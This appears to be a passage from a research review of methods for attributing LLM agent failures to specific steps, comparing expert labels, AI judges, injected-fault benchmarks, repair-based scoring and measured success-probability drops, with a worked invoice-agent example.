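Under this standard, anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should restore the state, change only that part of the history, continue with the same agent and compare the results. They can instead use an estimation method that has been checked against such experiments. They should also report how well the restored state reproduces the original run when nothing is changed. A claim about what would have happened in this run needs an exact match. For a claim about tendencies, the restored and original runs need only have similar results over many repetitions, within a margin chosen in advance.

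Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined replay methods including DoVer, CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay, and say that none of them reports such a measurement. Shah's program is meant to report how often a replayed action matches the original, but his paper gives no figure.

The standard is still a proposal. Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed an experiment that would follow it, with eight versions of an agent's history, but haven't run it. Their test of snapshots used a script in one simulated environment, and they don't know whether the same small differences would change what a language model does. Exact matches may also be impossible with hosted models, in which case many developers could make claims only about tendencies.

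They acknowledge that changing only the history can create a situation that no real run would contain. Suppose the invoice agent saved the wrong address in a draft at step 1. If the developer restores the state before step 3 and edits only the agent's record of its earlier steps, the agent will read that it found the right address but see the wrong one in the draft. It might run the review only because of that contradiction. To find out what difference the wrong address made, the developer has to restore the state before step 1, so that the draft changes along with the record.

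## Do people and AI judges name the steps that the tests name?

Reruns are expensive, and many logs have no checkpoint to restart from. Most studies therefore check a diagnosis against a reference label, the step that someone else named as at fault. For Who&When, Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 184 failed runs. The experts were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels, but each run still got a single step as its label.

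An AI judge is a language model that reads a failed run and names a step. In 2025, the best method that Zhang and colleagues tried matched 14.2% of the labels. Newer models do much better when simply asked. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these scores:

| Model | Runs from automatically built systems | Runs from hand-built systems |
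|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

The runs in the first column average 9 steps and those in the second average 29, so a random guess would match about 11% of the labels in the first and 3% in the second. All the scores in the second column are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that only 28 runs were tested, in which case one run changes a score by 3.6 points. The method from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, which uses the internal signals of a much smaller model, reached 47.6% and 34.5%.

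A match shows that the judge and the experts chose the same step, but not that the outcome depended on it. Like the paper by Xia and colleagues, *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines its target as the earliest step whose correction makes the run succeed, but scores its method against the labels in Who&When, which experts assigned by reading the logs. The method agreed with those labels more often than the best earlier method did, by 5.7 and 9.2 percentage points on the two kinds of run.

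### Three experts who didn't have to agree

When experts are unsure, their disagreements may be worth keeping. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes MP-Bench, a collection for which three experts read the same 289 logs. Each expert independently marked every step that helped cause the failure and wrote down what the agent should have done instead.

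Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. These figures imply that when one expert marked a step, any given colleague had also marked it about 48% of the time. The disagreement rate between some pairs of experts reached about 60%.

According to In and colleagues, the experts disagree because they have different ideas of how to do the task. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another might accept an attempt to write code. The experts are then comparing the run with different correct runs, much as people can disagree about what should replace a step in a but-for test.

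But experts could also mark different steps while agreeing on every equation in the model. In the invoice run, an expert looking for but-for causes would mark the skipped review, and one looking for mistakes in the invoice would mark the address and the total. An expert may also miss something in a long log. The study didn't tell the experts to adopt a particular view of failure, so its figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

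In and colleagues argue that AI judges seemed poor at this task only because earlier studies accepted one answer per run. They ran six models three times on each log and ranked the steps by the number of runs in which a model named them. They compared this ranking with the experts' ranking, using a measure that equals 1 for a perfect match and gives most weight to the top of the list.

Suppose all three experts mark the skipped review, two mark the wrong address and one marks the wrong total. In one version of the measure, a step's value is the share of experts who marked it, and second and third place count 63% and 50% as much as first. A judge that names only the wrong address scores 0.42. If the reference labeled only the skipped review, the same answer would score 0.

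With this version, the models scored between 0.39 and 0.58 on hand-built systems, compared with 0.24 for random answers. On automatically built systems, the best model scored 0.81, compared with 0.42 for random answers. On those systems o3-mini scored 0.41, slightly below chance, although In and colleagues say that every model did substantially better than chance. On another version, which gives more weight to steps marked by several experts, o3-mini did beat chance.

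These results support only part of the argument. Scoring against a single label marks some reasonable answers wrong, since even experts often choose different steps. But In and colleagues also changed the runs, the models and the scoring, so any of these could have raised the scores. Newer models match about half the single labels on Who&When's shorter runs, so the earlier low scores seem to be largely due to weaker models. A better test would score the same answers twice, once against one expert's labels and once against all three experts' labels, and compare each score with chance.

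### Failures with a known cause

Another approach is to put a known error into a run, so that the faulty step doesn't have to be identified afterwards. *Who&When Pro* (Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,326 failed runs made this way, on tasks from 26 existing test sets. Its builders replay a successful run exactly up to some step, inject one error there and let the run continue. They keep the result only if the run now fails, and they label the step with the injected error as the one at fault.

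This makes the labelled step a but-for cause, provided nothing else changed the outcome. NESS and the Halpern–Pearl definitions count every but-for cause as a cause, so the accounts agree on the runs this procedure is meant to produce.

This procedure leaves out the cases on which the tests disagree. Suppose a run succeeds with the right address and total, although the agent skips the review. If we inject the wrong address, the run fails and we keep it. If we then inject the wrong total as well, the outcome stays the same, so the second error doesn't qualify for a label. The procedure therefore can't correctly label the original invoice run, where either error was enough to cause the failure. A judge's score on runs labeled this way also can't show whether the judge would name both errors, one or neither in such a case.

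Some overdetermined runs could still end up in the dataset by accident, because the agent makes its own choices after the injected error. With the wrong address injected at step 1, the invoice agent fails whenever it skips the review, and in a quarter of those failures it also gets the total wrong. Only the address is labeled as the error. In the other three quarters, the address and the skipped review are both but-for causes, but the label is still only the address. Deng and colleagues note that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers.

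One could build a more informative collection by injecting faults in pairs. *VERSE* (2026) injected single faults into 297 successful runs, replayed them, and also tried some faults in pairs. Two faults together made 81.0% of runs fail, more than either fault alone. That figure includes runs where only one of the faults was enough to cause failure, runs where either was enough, and runs that needed both. To tell these apart, we would replay each run with neither fault, with each fault alone, and with both. If each fault alone causes a failure, the run with both is overdetermined, and we could see which of the two people and AI judges name.

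### Finding the label without finding the fault

The known cause also has to look like an ordinary mistake. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined the two systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. They trained a simple classifier to score each step from its words alone, without the task or any other step. It picked the injected error in all 311 runs of a text game and in 95% of the other system's 3,276 runs. GPT-4.1, given the whole run, found 59% of the errors in the text game.

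In one of the game's runs, the agent says that a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that it hasn't found the book. A reader has to compare the two steps to see the mistake. The classifier couldn't compare steps, so it must have used some difference in how the injected steps were written. It gave the most weight to common words such as "already", "so" and "now".

The text game also has a simpler clue to the step at fault. The builders inject an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, and in this system the steps after that contain no reasoning. Choosing the last step with any reasoning is therefore correct in 310 of the 311 runs.

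Xu and Gao trained two small models on these labels, and both matched at least 99.7% of them. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, even though the error was still at the same step. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. Even if the labels are correct, a judge can learn to reproduce them without learning to diagnose errors.

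The mix of injected and natural failures can also determine which judge looks better. The AFTraj test set has 108 injected failures and 55 natural ones. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn at a time each found 82 of the 163 errors. The classifier found 66% of the injected errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. Part of this difference may come from the tasks, since all the coding failures were injected and most of the failures in tool-using tasks were natural.

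The same problem complicates a claim by Zheng and colleagues that models' activations contain more information about failures than their answers do. A 7-billion-parameter model named the labelled step in 13% of Who&When's shorter runs, but a classifier trained on the model's activations found it in 48%. Some of that gap may come from the classifier learning where annotators tend to put their labels, since it was trained on labelled runs and the model had to answer without them. In AFTraj, a similar classifier found 78% of the injected errors but only 31% of the natural ones.

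### Scoring the repair

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, score judges without labels. They ask a judge to choose a step in a failed run and write one replacement action. They then replay the run from that step five times with the replacement and five times with the agent's original action. The judge's score is the difference between the two success rates.

On the invoice, running the review would score the full 100 points, so a judge could get full marks without mentioning either error.

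Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures in a simulated online shop. The best score was 51.3 points, and the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. They also cite Naagarajan and Streif's finding that a judge who always names the last step would match 67% to 96% of the labels in existing collections. That shortcut works less well when the judge has to repair the run. Making one strong model act at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

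Every model left the same five failures unrepaired. Some of these may have needed more than one change, which a single replacement can't supply. The score measures whether a repair works, so two judges can both score well by choosing different steps. It doesn't show which steps had already damaged the agent's chances.

### The chance of success after every step

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measure those chances directly. They restart an agent after a given step, let it continue many times with the steps it has left, and count how often it succeeds. If V(t) is the chance of success after step t, and V(0) is the chance before the run starts, then

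share of step t = (V(t−1) − V(t)) / V(0)

In a failed run the chance of success ends at 0, so the steps' shares add up to 1. A step that raises the chance gets a negative share. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest fall the "decisive step", whether or not correcting it would save the run. They also define a point of no return. After that step and every later one, they can say with 95% confidence that the chance of success is at most 0.15.

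The agent in their main experiment repairs bugs in real software. It attempted 150 tasks eight times each and solved 68% of them on average. They used the 21 tasks that it solved two to six times, because a fall in the chance of success is informative only if the agent sometimes succeeds. To restart a run, they repeated the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and checked every result against the log. They dropped runs that didn't match, which left 47 failed runs.

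Each run took an average of 331 restarts. The researchers first restarted the agent eight times at regular intervals, then narrowed down where its success rate fell most and restarted it up to 32 times on each side of those drops. In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts before a file search at step 6, and in none of 32 after it. The search had led the agent to the wrong part of the program. A reader might easily overlook such a step, since searching for a file isn't a mistake in itself.

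The largest fall in the agent's chance of success came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and usually at a step where the agent only read something. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the total fall. The agent lost its chances gradually in those runs, so anyone asked to name the one step at fault had to pick one even though there wasn't really one.

### Where the labels fell

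Four AI judges then named the first mistake in each run. A human with a software engineering background labelled 30 of the failed runs without knowing how they had ended, and so did a fifth model, Claude Opus 5.5.

| Position of the label | Four AI judges, 188 answers | Claude Opus 5.5, 30 answers | Human, 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the largest fall | 67 | 3 | 3 |
| At the largest fall | 7 | 1 | 2 |
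| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 | 8 | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 43 | 7 | 10 |
| "No mistake" | 26 | 11 | 7 |

Only 7 of the 188 answers from the four judges named the step with the largest fall. This count understates how well the judges did, because they had to find the first mistake, which can be a different step. In the invoice run, the first mistake is the wrong address but the largest fall comes at the skipped review, so a judge that correctly named the first mistake would be marked wrong.

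The largest fall is also hard to locate by measurement. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the curves they had found, it picked exactly the right step only 28% of the time. Even a judge that always knew the true step would therefore have matched the measured one in only about 53 of the 188 answers, which is still far more than 7.

Shen and colleagues also measured no fall at the labelled step for 107 (66%) of the 162 labels that named a step. This result doesn't depend on finding the largest fall. The same was true for 5 of the 10 labels from the human that they tested this way. If the agent was just as likely to succeed after a labelled step as before it, correcting that step alone is unlikely to have helped much.

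However, small falls in the chance of success are easy to miss. With 16 restarts on each side, a real fall from 0.5 to 0.4 would look like no fall about 35% of the time. A step can also contribute to a failure without lowering that chance, as the wrong total does in the invoice run. The measurement therefore shows that many labels don't mark where the agent lost its chance of success, but it can't show that those steps weren't causes.

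The judges didn't agree with one another either. The three main judges, which came from different generations, named the same step in only 3 of 57 runs, 10 of which were successful. The human and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on half of their 30 failed runs. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each reported a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs, whereas the human reported one in only 1. A mistake reported in a successful run may be real, since the agent may have repaired it later. But a program that restarted the agent at every reported mistake would discard many runs that were about to succeed.

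### Restarting at the label

Shen and colleagues calculated how much such a program would improve results. For each failed run, they looked for a restart point, the first step after which a new attempt with the remaining steps had a probability of success at least 0.1 higher than continuing the run. Restarting there would raise the overall success rate on these tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge labeled would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

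They then checked part of the calculation with new attempts. For each of 30 runs with a restart point, they started the agent again eight times, with the number of steps it would have had left. It succeeded in 39% of these attempts. The predicted rate was 45%, and the estimated rate for carrying on was 26%.

The comparison with the judges favors the measured restart points. Finding one takes many restarts of a run that has already failed, and the calculation assumes that a program using these measurements would never interrupt a successful run. So 57% is an estimate of how much knowing the agent's chances would help, not the result of a method that a developer could use during a run.

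The pattern of labels was similar when the agent was a smaller model. The judges named the step with the largest fall in 14 of 240 answers about 60 failed runs, and 63% of the tested labels showed no measured fall. The gain at the restart point was only 5 points, because this agent was less likely to succeed on a new attempt. Both agents came from the same model family and worked on the same set of coding tasks. All four main judges came from OpenAI. There was only one human annotator, so we can't tell how much people would differ.

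### The shares in the invoice run

For the invoice agent, the chance of avoiding a wrong invoice starts at 0.8. Dividing the fall at each step by 0.8 gives shares of 0.375, 0, 0.625 and 0. The skipped review has the largest share and is also the point of no return.

The table adds the shares for a run where the agent works out the total first, and the Shapley values for comparison:

| Step | Share, address first | Share, total first | Shapley value divided by 0.8 |
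|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong address | 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wrong total | 0 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Review skipped | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Invoice sent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three Halpern–Pearl definitions and the Shapley value treat the two errors alike in this run. The shares distinguish them only by their order.

There is good reason to consider the order when a program monitors the agent during a run, because the first error is the earliest sign that the invoice needs a review. That reason doesn't apply when a developer is choosing a permanent repair. In the recorded order, the wrong total has a share of 0, even though always getting the total right would prevent more failures than always getting the address right.

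The shares also change with the agent's habits, even when the log stays the same. If the agent never ran a review, the wrong address would have a share of 1 and the skipped review would have none. If it also got every address wrong, it would have no chance of success to lose, so the shares would be undefined. For a similar reason, Shen and colleagues left out the 28 tasks that their main agent never solved, although a developer may most want an explanation for failures like those.
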